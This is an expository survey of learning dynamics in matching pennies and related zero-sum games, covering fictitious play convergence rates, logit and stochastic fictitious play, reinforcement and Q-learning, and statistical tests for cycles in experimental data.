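Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play, the frequencies of players' actions converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, including matching pennies, however players break ties. Miyasawa extended convergence to all games with two actions per player in 1961, using a particular tie-breaking rule, and Metrick and Polak gave a geometric proof in 1994. Monderer and Sela found in 1996 that under other rules, fictitious play can fail to converge in some degenerate games of this size. In nondegenerate games of this size, it converges under any rule, because each has the same best responses as either a zero-sum game or a game in which both players always earn the same.

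When a zero-sum game has many equilibria, the frequencies approach the set of equilibria but may never settle on one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves this for games in which one player has a whole region of equilibrium mixes, each using every action. Suppose the column player in matching pennies gets a third, safe action that always wins half a penny. The row player may then play Heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 in equilibrium. While the row player's frequency of Heads is inside this range, the column player uses the safe action. This gives the row player no reason to change, so the row player repeats the same action until the frequency leaves the range again.

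Robinson's proof also implies a bound on the rate of convergence, which Shapiro worked out in 1958. In a game with m actions for one player and n for the other, the gap is at most of order t^(−1/(m + n − 2)). This is t^(−1/2) when each player has two actions, and the much slower t^(−1/18) when each has ten. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is t^(−1/2) in all zero-sum games. No faster rate can hold for all of them, because matching pennies is a counterexample.

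The conjecture stood for 55 years before Daskalakis and Pan disproved the version that lets players break ties arbitrarily. They generalised matching pennies to n actions, with a payoff of 1 when the players choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and built slow sequences of play for n + 1 actions by embedding those for n. When ties are broken so as to slow convergence, the gap falls only as t^(−1/n). This left open whether the conjecture holds under a fixed tie-breaking rule. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that it does for these games.

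Wang (2025) then settled the general question in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, one rock is followed by three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on, and the gap falls as t^(−1/2). Wang linked three copies of the game so that play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next. The links cancel part of the earlier progress, so each visit starts almost from scratch. After k visits, about 36k³ rounds have passed and the highest cumulative payoff is about 2k², so the gap is proportional to t^(−1/3). The game has ten actions per player, and no ties occur after the first round.

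Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, repeat this kind of step any number of times. Each stage adds one action that ends a long stretch of play and two groups of actions that reset the scores for the next. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls exactly as t^(−1/k). Eleven actions give t^(−1/3) and twenty give t^(−1/4). So no single power of t bounds the gap in all zero-sum games, even without ties after the first round. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in Lean.

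For two actions per player, Karlin's rate follows from Robinson's bound, however ties are broken. In matching pennies the rate also follows directly, because a quarter turn adds at most 2 to the size and takes at least about as many rounds as the size. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a larger game guarantee the same rate.

A small gap does not always mean that play is near equilibrium. Brandt and colleagues describe a game with three actions in which both players should use the third. After the first round, they instead play the second action for 2^k − 1 rounds (about a million when k = 20), because it is worse than the third by only 2^(−k) per round. Matching pennies cannot produce such a delay, since its equilibrium uses both actions and the gap is zero only at the centre.

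Discrete fictitious play is slow because it moves in rounds, whereas continuous fictitious play always converges at a rate of 1/t. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, recover this rate by choosing the length of each step to make the gap as small as possible, with a small minimum step so that the method cannot get stuck at a tie. In matching pennies, the ideal step would end exactly where a player becomes indifferent, so play would jump from one bend of the spiral to the next, with gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

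### Finite populations of best-responders

Populations follow the best-response dynamic only approximately, and Benaïm and Weibull's theorem does not cover this approximation because best responses jump when u or v changes sign. Gorodeisky (2009), in *Deterministic approximation of best-response dynamics for the Matching Pennies game*, uses a new notion, the "leading coordinate", to prove results of the same kind for random processes that follow the best-response dynamic on average. An earlier version, *Stochastic Dynamics for the Matching Pennies Game* (Gorodeisky, 2006), states the conclusion as convergence to the unique equilibrium.

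A simple model can be used to estimate how close a finite population gets to equilibrium. Suppose each role has N people, who reconsider one at a time and take the currently better action. Each crossing of a centre line pushes the state outwards by about 2/N on average, which is the effect of one person's switch on u or v. The inward pull per quarter turn is about D². The push and pull balance at D = √(2/N), and chance adds variation of the same order. With 200 people in each role, D is typically about 0.1, and the share of Heads mostly stays between 45% and 55%. With eight in each role, the share swings between roughly 25% and 75%.

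This typical distance shrinks as N^(−1/2), faster than the N^(−1/4) rate of the payoff-adjusted replicator dynamics. An action also cannot die out for good, because people who best-respond do not need anyone to copy. The population keeps cycling, but when it is large, the cycles are small and short.

### Shapley's game and stable cycles

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to find an equilibrium even in the long run. In one version of his example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, and each earns 1 for a win and nothing for a loss or a tie, so their payoffs don't add up to a constant. From most starting beliefs, play settles into a loop through the six outcomes in which someone wins.

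Runs grow geometrically in Shapley's game but only linearly in matching pennies. In Shapley's game, each run lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a lap takes about ten times as long as the previous lap. The latest run always makes up about a third of the rounds played so far, and the frequencies keep swinging forever. In matching pennies, the k-th run lasts k rounds out of about k²/2, so its share is about 2/k, which tends to zero.

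Biggar and Papadimitriou turn this comparison into a general test. Between two switches, cumulative payoffs change linearly, so a matrix describes each switch, and the product of these matrices describes a whole loop. The loop is stable if the product has a single dominant eigenvalue and the payoffs in the direction of its eigenvector follow the loop. That eigenvalue is then greater than 1, so runs grow geometrically. In matching pennies, the cumulative payoffs return to where they started after each lap. The loop of four cells is persistent, because all nearby paths follow it, but it isn't stable, because those paths stay on diamonds of different sizes.

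The same test works for the replicator dynamics. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a loop is stable under one dynamic exactly when it is stable under the other, because replicator paths approach best-response paths as cumulative payoffs grow large. For the same reason, the replicator's orbits look like diamonds far from the centre.

Cumulative payoffs determine whether a matching-pennies loop persists inside a larger game. It persists exactly when the mixed equilibrium of its four cells is an equilibrium of the whole game. If the row player gets a third action that always earns 0.1, that action's cumulative payoff eventually overtakes those of Heads and Tails, whose averages tend to zero, and play leaves the loop. If the third action always earns −0.1, play stays in the loop.

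If one player has only two actions, such loops are the only kind of cycle that can last. Berger proves that continuous fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every nondegenerate game of this type, however many actions the other player has. The proof projects the path onto a plane whose axes are the two-action player's mix and payoff advantage. Projected paths cannot cross, so a path that failed to converge would have to approach a closed polygon. An argument using similar triangles rules out such a polygon.

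Loops of four cells are also common in large random games. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study players who take turns and best-respond to the opponent's last action rather than to the full history of play. With n actions each and random zero-sum payoffs, the number of four-cell loops approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1/2 as n grows, so about 39% of large games contain at least one. The longest loop has length of order √n, and the probability that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists tends to zero.

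## Noisy best responses and reinforcement learning

Under the best-response dynamic, people react as strongly to an opponent who shows Heads 51% of the time as to one who shows it 90% of the time. Under the logit dynamic, their response changes gradually with that percentage. People choose the better action more often, but they sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the payoff difference is small.

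In matching pennies, Heads earns the row player 2v more than Tails. Logit choice sets the odds of Heads to e^(2bv), where b now measures sensitivity to payoffs. At b = 0, both players choose Heads half the time, and as b grows, their choices approach the exact best response. With b = 5, the row player chooses Heads 73% of the time against an opponent who plays 55% Heads, and 99% of the time against one who plays 75% Heads.

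These odds correspond to a centred share of tanh(bv). If a small share of the people in each role reconsider at every moment, the state follows

u' = tanh(bv) − u and v' = −tanh(bu) − v.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, model the noise in two ways. In the first, a random shock changes each action's payoff before every choice, and the person takes the action with the highest total. Independent shocks from the Gumbel (extreme value) distribution produce logit choice. In the second, people choose their probabilities directly and incur a penalty that rises as the mix becomes more lopsided. They prove that any sufficiently smooth distribution of shocks has an equivalent penalty, so one can analyse random choice as exact maximisation of a slightly different payoff. With four or more actions, however, some penalties have no equivalent distribution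 of shocks.

### A spiral with a fixed rate of shrinkage

The centre is the only rest point. If u were positive at rest, the second equation would make v negative, and the first would then make u negative. Near the centre tanh(bv) is about bv, so the equations become u' = bv − u and v' = −bu − v, with eigenvalues

−1 ± ib.

A lap takes 2π/b units of time and multiplies the distance from the centre by e^(−2π/b). With b = 5, a lap takes 1.26 units and shrinks the distance to about 28% of its starting value. With b = 20, a lap takes 0.31 units and shrinks the distance to about 73%.

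Every path in the square converges to the centre, because ln cosh(bu) + ln cosh(bv) decreases along it. The rate of change is −b[u tanh(bu) + v tanh(bv)], which is negative except at the centre. The terms for each player's reaction to the other cancel, as they do in the energy of the replicator dynamics, leaving only the damping terms.

When b is large, paths far from the centre closely follow the best-response spiral, in which each lap is shorter than the last. Once the state is within about 1/b of the centre, people respond in proportion to the payoff difference, and the lap length settles at 2π/b.

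### Steps that are too large

Suppose people adjust in rounds, so that u becomes u + h(tanh(bv) − u) and v becomes v + h(−tanh(bu) − v). Here h is the share of each population that reconsiders in a round. It can also be the weight that a single player gives to the latest round when forming beliefs. Near the centre, each round multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − h)² + h²b² = 1 − 2h + h²(1 + b²).

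This is below 1 only if h(1 + b²) is less than 2. Noise therefore makes the equilibrium stable for a range of step sizes, whereas simultaneous multiplicative weights moves play away from equilibrium at every step size. The range narrows quickly as players become more sensitive to payoffs. If everyone reconsiders in every round (h = 1), the equilibrium is stable only for b below 1.

For b = 5 the threshold is h = 1/13, or about 7.7%. With h = 0.05, which is below the threshold, players would spiral into the equilibrium. With h = 0.1, the same players' distance from the centre grows by about 43% per lap of 12 rounds while they are near it. Further out, tanh flattens and the response weakens, so the growth stops. Play settles on a limit cycle about 0.16 from the centre, with laps of 14 rounds and a share of Heads that swings between 42% and 58%.

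### Stochastic fictitious play

The logit dynamic also gives the average motion of stochastic fictitious play, a learning rule for two individuals that Fudenberg and Kreps introduced. Each player tracks the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, and shocks disturb the payoffs before every choice. If v is the opponent's centred frequency of Heads and the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the row player chooses Heads with probability (1 + tanh(bv))/2.

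In round t + 1, u changes on average by (tanh(bv) − u)/(t + 1). On the time scale τ = ln t, this becomes the logit dynamic, just as ordinary fictitious play becomes the best-response dynamic.

A random process need not end where its average motion ends. Hofbauer and Sandholm illustrate this with a flow that runs clockwise around a circle and stops at a single point. Every path of the flow ends there, but chance can push the state past that point and start another circuit. Matching pennies has no such circuit, because the flow leads inwards everywhere. Each new round also moves the frequencies less than the one before.

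Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, proved convergence with probability one for two players with two actions each, if the disturbed game has at most countably many equilibria. The frequencies of the four action pairs also converge, and in matching pennies with independent shocks each tends to one quarter. Hofbauer and Sandholm extended convergence to all two-player zero-sum games. Perkins and Leslie (2014), in *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets*, proved convergence for zero-sum games in which players choose from a continuous range. For populations, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, proved global stability in zero-sum games under four models with disturbed payoffs.

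Since the choice probabilities depend continuously on the frequencies, they converge too. Stochastic fictitious play therefore meets Fudenberg and Kreps's requirement that intended behaviour converge, not only beliefs. However, Benaïm and Hirsch prove that play in Jordan's three-player matching pennies almost certainly fails to converge if the noise is small enough.

### The fluctuations that remain

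After many rounds, the standard deviation of each player's centred frequency is close to 1/√t, the same as for a player who tosses a fair coin, because the players' reactions to each other rotate deviations without enlarging them. The choice probabilities vary more, since each player magnifies the other's deviation by b. With b = 5, the probability of Heads typically differs from one half by about 20 percentage points after 100 rounds and by 2.5 points after 10,000.

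These deviations tend to turn clockwise, but more and more slowly. A lap takes 2π/b units of ln t, so with b = 5 the number of rounds played grows 3.5-fold per lap. A lap that starts at round 100 ends near round 350, and the next ends near round 1,230.

If players instead give the latest round a fixed weight h, the fluctuations never fade. As long as the equilibrium is stable, the variance of each centred belief is about h/(2 − h(1 + b²)). With b = 5 and h = 0.01, the average motion leads to equilibrium, but chance keeps the believed share of Heads about 4 percentage points from one half. The choice probabilities differ from one half by about 17 points and complete a cycle roughly every 125 rounds. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) describes a similar effect in a cooperation game, where players who estimate each other's strategy from small samples of moves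 can keep oscillating.

Convergence also requires that the shocks stay the same size relative to average payoffs. In *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, Dziwoki and Horčík (2026) add Gumbel shocks of fixed size to cumulative payoffs, so the noise matters less as the totals grow. The rule is then equivalent to multiplicative weights with randomly drawn actions, so current play moves away from equilibrium. The players' average mixes still come within a gap of ε from equilibrium after an expected number of rounds of order (ln n)/ε², where n is the number of actions.

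### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's mixed strategy is a noisy best response to the other's. With logit choice, it is a rest point of the logit dynamic. Benaïm and Hirsch call the same idea with general shocks a "Nash distribution equilibrium". Hofbauer and Sandholm show that as the shocks vanish, any limit of such rest points is a Nash equilibrium.

In standard matching pennies the quantal response equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2) for every b, but unequal payoffs move it away from the Nash equilibrium. Suppose again that the row player earns 5 instead of 1 when both coins show Heads. Heads then earns the row player 8y − 2 more than Tails, and it earns the column player 2 − 4x more. The quantal response equilibrium solves

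ln(x/(1 − x)) = b(8y − 2) and ln(y/(1 − y)) = b(2 − 4x).

| Sensitivity b | Row player's Heads, x | Column player's Heads, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.419 |
| 1 | 0.668 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.255 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The row player's higher payoff changes only the column player's mix in the Nash equilibrium, but in the quantal response equilibrium it also makes the row player choose Heads more often. A noisy column player plays Heads less than half the time only if Heads pays less than Tails, which requires x to be above 1/2. A noisy row player plays Heads more than half the time only if Heads pays more than Tails, which requires y to be above 1/4. As b rises from zero, x first rises and then falls back towards 1/2.

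Paths of the logit dynamic spiral into this shifted point. For b = 5 the eigenvalues there are about −1 ± 6.1i, so each lap cuts the distance to the point to about 0.36 of what it was. Experimenters often estimate b from subjects' choices. Goeree and colleagues used a model that adds risk aversion to noisy best responses.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

Stochastic fictitious play requires players to know their own payoffs in each cell and to observe the opponent's actions. A player who lacks this information can still repeat actions that have worked well. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, applied a psychological learning theory that Bush and Mosteller developed in the 1950s, in which the player raises the probability of the action just used in proportion to the payoff it brought.

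Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. After a win, the probability of the winning action moves a fraction θ of the way towards 1, and after a loss nothing changes. The row player wins with Heads with probability xy, which raises x by θ(1 − x), and wins with Tails with probability (1 − x)(1 − y), which lowers x by θx. The average change in x is therefore

θx(1 − x)v,

and the average change in y is −θy(1 − y)u. These are the replicator equations at θ/2 times the usual speed. Schlag's imitation rule gives the same expressions, with copying another winner in place of repeating one's own wins. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit, with smaller steps and more frequent rounds. Over a fixed stretch of time, the two players' probabilities then follow a closed orbit.

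At any fixed θ, chance moves play outwards. In each round only the winner's probabilities change. If the row player wins with Heads, the product P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is multiplied by (1 − θ)(1 + θ(1 − x)/x), and the other three cells have similar factors. Weighted by the probabilities of the cells, these factors average exactly

(1 − θ)(1 + θ) = 1 − θ²

at every state inside the square. Only chance lowers the expected value of P, as under the local update rule in a finite population.

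With θ = 0.1, a small lap takes about 126 rounds and the expected value of P halves every 69 rounds. With θ = 0.01, a small lap takes about 1,260 rounds and the expected value of P halves every 6,900 rounds, or about five and a half laps, so the orbits are easier to recognise. P tends to zero with probability one for any θ.

Behavior at the edges depends on the payoff from losing. If it is zero, losers keep their probabilities unchanged and eventually try the other side of the coin, although the waits become very long. If it is small but positive, even a loss reinforces the action. The probability of switching then shrinks in every round, and play can stay in a corner forever, with the same player always losing. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a constant step size, learning may converge to a combination of fixed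 actions that is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Urns and ever slower cycles

If experienced players change their behaviour less, the steps shrink over time. Posch (1994), in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm for 2x2 Games*, gives each player an urn with two types of ball, one for each action. The player draws a ball, plays its action, puts it back and adds a number of balls of that type equal to the payoff, which must be positive. The player then rescales the contents to n balls at round n, keeping the proportions the same.

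A payoff therefore changes the proportions by an amount of order 1/n, and on average the proportions follow the replicator dynamics on the time scale ln n. Posch proved that the quantity conserved by the replicator dynamics converges with probability one, and that with positive probability play keeps circling the equilibrium near one of the closed orbits. Otherwise play converges to the equilibrium or to the boundary. The published version, *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games* (Posch, 1997), reports cycling with positive probability for games with a mixed equilibrium.

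The cycles are slow. A small replicator lap takes 2π units of time, so in matching pennies the total number of rounds played grows by a factor of e^(2π), about 535, with each lap. A lap that starts at round 100 ends after about 53,500 rounds. Most of the rounds played so far therefore fall in the latest part of the latest lap, so the time average does not settle. For small orbits, its swings are about 71% as wide as those of play itself.

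Critics of cycling models object that players should notice cycles. Posch replies that cyclic behaviour does occur in human conflicts, citing the pig cycle. In this model, a player would have to compare behaviour across tens of thousands of rounds to notice a cycle.

The chance of getting stuck in a corner depends on the urn's size. Suppose the player keeps nC balls, rather than n, at round n. While an action goes unused, its share shrinks roughly as n^(−π/C), where π is the payoff from the other action. If π is greater than C, the sum of these shares over all rounds is finite, and the player may never try the unused action again. Hopkins and Posch report that in any game where each player has two actions, learning cannot converge to an unstable corner if C exceeds every payoff.

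### Erev and Roth's rule

The economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth used an urn rule without rescaling to explain behaviour in experiments. Each action has a propensity that grows by the payoff whenever the player uses the action, and the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. Ianni explains that the rule combines the law of effect (people repeat successful actions) with the power law of practice (learning is fastest at the start).

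Without rescaling, the total in a player's urn equals past earnings plus a starting amount. A new payoff changes the proportions less when past earnings are high, so the player who has been losing learns faster. Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, found that equations related to Maynard Smith's payoff-adjusted replicator dynamics govern the rule's long-run behaviour. Beggs also proved that strategies converge to equilibrium in constant-sum games with two actions each and a unique mixed equilibrium. The theorem covers matching pennies once a constant is added to make all payoffs positive. Two players who follow the rule therefore reach equilibrium in the limit, even though they see only their own payoffs.

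Hopkins and Posch ruled out convergence to corners that are not Nash equilibria, which include all four corners in matching pennies. The probability of an action in round n is at least its initial propensity divided by the largest total propensity possible by that round. These lower bounds shrink as 1/n, so their sum over all rounds is infinite and the player keeps returning to every action. Earlier proofs had relied on a theorem about random processes that does not apply at corners, where the randomness vanishes.

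Beggs's theorem does not give a rate of convergence, but the payoff-adjusted dynamics suggest that convergence is too slow to observe in a laboratory session. Suppose a win pays 3 and a loss 1, so C = 2. A small lap then takes 12.6 units of ln n, during which the number of rounds grows about 290,000-fold. Halving the distance to equilibrium from 0.2 to 0.1 takes at least 600 units, which multiplies the number of rounds by about 10^260.

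The theorem also requires payoffs that sum to a constant. Hopkins and Posch could not extend it to games like the one above where the row player earns 5, because multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant changes the payoff-adjusted dynamics.

Information about forgone payoffs speeds up learning. Funai (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games*, studies players who also see the payoff the other action would have given and reinforce that action too. Under conditions that cover matching pennies, play converges to a state in which each action's probability is proportional to its expected payoff. In the standard game with background payoff C, the average motion is u' = v/C − u and v' = −u/C − v on the time scale ln n, with eigenvalues −1 ± i/C. The linear terms now move play toward equilibrium, so an initial deviation shrinks roughly as 1/n.

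### Q-learning and the exploration rate

Q-learning, a standard machine learning method, keeps an estimate of each action's payoff instead of a running total. After each round, the estimate for the action just used moves a fraction α of the way towards the payoff received. Under Boltzmann exploration, the odds of Heads are e^((Q_H − Q_T)/T), where Q_H and Q_T are the estimates for Heads and Tails and T is the exploration rate. The player chooses almost at random when T is high, and almost always picks the action with the higher estimate when T is low.

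Rarely used actions have outdated estimates. A common correction divides α by the probability of the action, so that both estimates adjust equally fast on average. The log odds r = (Q_H − Q_T)/T then change by α(2v/T − r) per round on average. With T/α rounds as the unit of time, the two players' log odds follow

r' = 2v − Tr and s' = −2u − Ts.

These are the replicator equations with a damping term that pulls each player towards even odds. Near the centre the eigenvalues are

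−T ± i.

A small lap still takes 2π units of time, but it now multiplies the distance by e^(−2πT). With T = 0.2 the factor is 0.28, the same as for the logit dynamic with b = 5. The two agree because a stochastic fictitious player's log odds are 2b times the centred belief and so obey the same equations, with T = 1/b and time running b times as fast. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) shows more generally that stochastic fictitious play and reinforcement learning with experimentation both follow perturbed versions of the replicator dynamics on average, so in many cases they have the same long-run behaviour.

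Damping reduces the replicator's energy E at the rate 2T(ur + vs), which is positive everywhere except at the centre, so every path converges. At T = 0.02, each lap removes only about 12% of the distance to the centre. The rest point is the quantal response equilibrium with b = 1/T. With unequal payoffs, more exploration damps the cycle faster but generally moves its centre further from the Nash equilibrium. Large updates can again undo the damping, since the equilibrium is stable only if α(1 + 1/T²) is less than 2, which requires α below 0.077 when T = 0.2.

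In larger games, reinforcement learners can behave in more complicated ways. Sato and a co-author derived coupled replicator equations for groups of such learners and found stable limit cycles and deterministic chaos in rock-paper-scissors.

### The rules compared

The table lists what each rule predicts in standard matching pennies. The durations of small laps are in units of time unless the table gives rounds or generations. With unequal payoffs, the logit dynamic, stochastic fictitious play and Q-learning lead to the quantal response equilibrium instead of the Nash equilibrium.

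| Rule | Information used | Path | Length of a small lap | Time average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | another person's action and payoff | closed orbit | 2π | equilibrium |
| Payoff-adjusted replicator | the same, relative to the average payoff | slow inward spiral | 2πC | equilibrium |
| Local imitation, finite population | another person's action and payoff | random drift to the edges | 2π/w generations | ends at a corner |
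| Multiplicative weights, simultaneous | payoffs of both actions | outward spiral | about 2π/h rounds | equilibrium |
| Multiplicative weights, alternating | payoffs of both actions | closed loop | about 2π/h rounds | equilibrium |
| Multiplicative weights, optimistic | payoffs of both actions, last two rounds | inward spiral | about 2π/h rounds | equilibrium |
| Best-response dynamic | opponents' current mix | inward spiral | about 4 times the distance from the centre | equilibrium |
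| Fictitious play | opponent's past actions | beliefs spiral in, actions circle the corners | each lap 16 rounds longer than the last, without ties | equilibrium |
| Logit dynamic | opponents' current mix | inward spiral | 2π/b | equilibrium |
| Logit choice in steps, h(1 + b²) > 2 | opponents' current mix | limit cycle | 14 rounds for b = 5, h = 0.1 | equilibrium |
| Stochastic fictitious play | opponent's past actions | noisy inward spiral | rounds grow by a factor of e^(2π/b) | equilibrium |
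| Reinforcement, fixed step θ | own payoffs | orbits that drift outwards | 4π/θ rounds | need not reach equilibrium |
| Posch's urn | own payoffs | closed orbit, with positive probability | rounds grow 535-fold | keeps swinging while play cycles |
| Erev and Roth's rule | own payoffs | extremely slow inward spiral | rounds grow by a factor of e^(2πC) | equilibrium |
| Boltzmann Q-learning, small steps | own payoffs | inward spiral | 2π | equilibrium |

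## Detecting a cycle in noisy laboratory data

The rules compared above predict the average path of a group, but experimental data are much noisier. In a typical experiment with population matching, four subjects play each role, and in every round a computer pairs each of them with a random member of the other side. The share choosing Heads in a role can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so the square becomes a grid of 25 states. All eight subjects may change their action between rounds. If they all toss fair coins, the state typically jumps by about 0.5 per round, half the width of the square, with no preferred direction. A cycle appears as a slight bias in the direction of these jumps.

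### Why averages and plots miss cycles

A simple rule can generate a cycle that is hard to detect. Suppose subjects who have just won repeat their action, and subjects who have just lost switch with probability h. Each pair either stays in its cell or moves one cell clockwise, and the computer then forms new pairs.

Pairs are as likely to enter any cell as to leave it, so in the long run all combinations of the eight choices are equally common. The group therefore visits each of the 25 states exactly as often as a group of coin tossers would, with 14% of rounds at the centre and 0.4% at each corner. Its average choices and payoffs also match theirs.

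A cycle is hard to see in a plot of the path because, with h = 0.2, the random part of a move is typically about 0.2 long and the clockwise part only about 0.07.

Wang and Yao (2021) write in *Human Social Cycling Spectrum* that research on a four-action zero-sum game, which O'Neill first tested in 1987, concentrated on long-run frequencies and the sequences of individual players, and seldom examined the path of the whole group. They add that human choices are so random that patterns of movement are hard to test, especially when people play in rounds. In Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, data from twelve groups showed significant evidence of cycling only after each group had played at least 150 rounds.

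### Four measures applied to one path

The table shows an invented path for a group with four subjects per role. The count and the angular momentum in each row refer to the move from that round to the next. Clockwise movement has a positive sign.

| Round | State (x, y) | Crossing count | Angular momentum | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.5 | (−0.25, −0.25) |
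| 3 | (0.25, 0.25) | −1/2 | −0.25 | (−0.125, 0) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.25) | 1/2 | 0.25 | (0, 0) |
| 5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 | (−0.125, 0.25) |
| 6 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 7 | (0.75, 0.75) | – | – | – |

**Cycle counting** records crossings of a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the square, here straight down from the centre. Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, count a full crossing as 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, and a move that starts or ends on the line as a half. The total is the net rotation, which is 1 for this path.

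When players independently play the equilibrium, the expected net rotation is zero, but chance still produces large ones. Over 300 rounds, the net rotation of a group of coin tossers has a standard deviation of about 4.3 turns. A cycle with one net turn every 30 rounds adds 10 turns in that time, so data from several groups can establish it, but data from a single group may not.

The total also depends on where the line starts. In one game that Xu and colleagues analyse, the equilibrium is at (0.91, 0.09). With four subjects per role, only moves to or from the right edge of the grid can cross a line drawn down from that point. If subjects circle a point nearer the centre, the count misses most of their cycles.

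**The velocity measure** is half the difference between the next state and the previous one. *Observation of Evolutionary Velocity Field in Matching Pennies Game* (Xu and Wang, 2011) assigns it to the current state and averages it over all visits to that state. The invented path visits (0.25, 0.25) twice, and the average velocity there is (−0.125, 0.125), pointing up and to the left, as clockwise rotation requires. Playing the rounds in reverse order would reverse every velocity.

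Independent random play gives an average velocity of zero at every state, because the next and previous states have the same distribution. The move from the current state to the next would not average zero on its own, because coin tossers at a corner will probably be nearer the centre in the next round. But they were probably nearer the centre in the previous round too, so subtracting the previous state from the next cancels the effect.

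**Angular momentum** for data in steps is

v(t)u(t + 1) − u(t)v(t + 1),

which is twice the area of the triangle between the centre and the two successive states, with a minus sign for counterclockwise moves. It averages 0.33 over the six moves in the table. Zia, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Manifest and Subtle Cyclic Behavior in Nonequilibrium Steady States*, prefer it to measuring angles, which exaggerate motion near the centre, where a tiny step can swing the angle by half a turn. Its long-run average is also the same whichever reference point one chooses, as Weiss, Fox-Kemper and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nonequilibrium oscillations, probability angular momentum, and the climate system*.

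If subjects choose by tossing a coin, the expected average move is zero. With four subjects per role, a single move has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the average over 300 rounds has a standard error of 0.02.

To test for **detailed balance**, experimenters count the moves in each direction between each pair of states. If play is independent with fixed probabilities, the two counts are equal on average. In the table, the moves between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25) balance, but the other four moves have no moves in the reverse direction.

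The test needs a lot of data. The 25 states form 300 pairs, so a session of 300 rounds has at most one move per pair on average. Coin tossers would move from (0.75, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.25) an average of only 2.6 times in such a session, and back equally often. Experimenters therefore have to pool sessions or merge states. However, the test can detect circulation that cancels out in a single total, such as clockwise motion in one part of the square and counterclockwise motion in another.

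### Noise keeps a damped system turning

All four measures can establish rotation, but rotation does not imply that the underlying cycle lasts. The rule under which losers switch with probability h illustrates this. Subjects who have won are already using the best reply to the coin they last saw. The rule therefore amounts to playing that best reply with probability h and repeating the old action otherwise. Averaged over each role, the expected next state is

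(1 − h)u + hv and (1 − h)v − hu.

In a very large group, chance averages out and the state follows these equations. With h = 0.2, each round turns the state clockwise by 14 degrees and multiplies its distance from the centre by 0.82. A lap takes 26 rounds, by which time less than 1% of the original distance is left. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and the group would settle too quickly for a cycle to be noticeable.

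In a group with N subjects per role, chance keeps pushing the state away from the centre. Since all combinations of choices are equally common in the long run, the averages of u² and v² are both 1/N. Inserting the expected next state into the formula for angular momentum gives h(u² + v²), so the long-run average is

2h/N.

With h = 0.2 and four subjects per role, this is 0.1, about five times the standard error for players who choose by coin toss over 300 rounds. The average never fades, because new random displacements keep occurring and each one turns clockwise before it dies out.

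Physicists call such noise-driven rotation a quasi-cycle. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (Sanders, Galla and Shapiro, 2011) simulates it in matching pennies. Each player moves towards higher payoffs, while a memory of their own past mixes pulls them back. The players converge to equilibrium if they know each other's mix, but keep circling it if they have to estimate that mix from the coins they see. When the estimates update ten times more slowly, the equilibrium becomes unstable and play follows a noisy limit cycle near the edges of the square.

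Net rotation at a constant rate is consistent with closed orbits, noisy inward spirals and limit cycles. A constant radius does not distinguish them either. Xu and colleagues compare the radius in the first and second halves of each session, because the replicator dynamics predict no change. But the radius of a noisy inward spiral also stays constant on average once the effect of the starting state has worn off.

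Their measure of radius has a further problem, because crossings in opposite directions cancel. In the invented path, every crossing is 0.25 from the centre, but the formula gives a radius of 0.125. A small value can mean a small cycle or a large one with many backward crossings.

### Why a velocity is not a period

The velocity measure hides the inward pull. For the switching rule, the expected previous state is (1 − h)u − hv and (1 − h)v + hu, which is the expected next state with the rotation reversed. Half the difference between the two is

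(hv, −hu).

This vector is exactly perpendicular to the radius, and its length is h times the distance from the centre. The velocity field looks like that of a closed orbit, though the rule produces a strongly damped spiral. So Xu and Wang's finding that velocities are perpendicular to the radius and grow with distance is compatible with both a closed orbit and a damped spiral.

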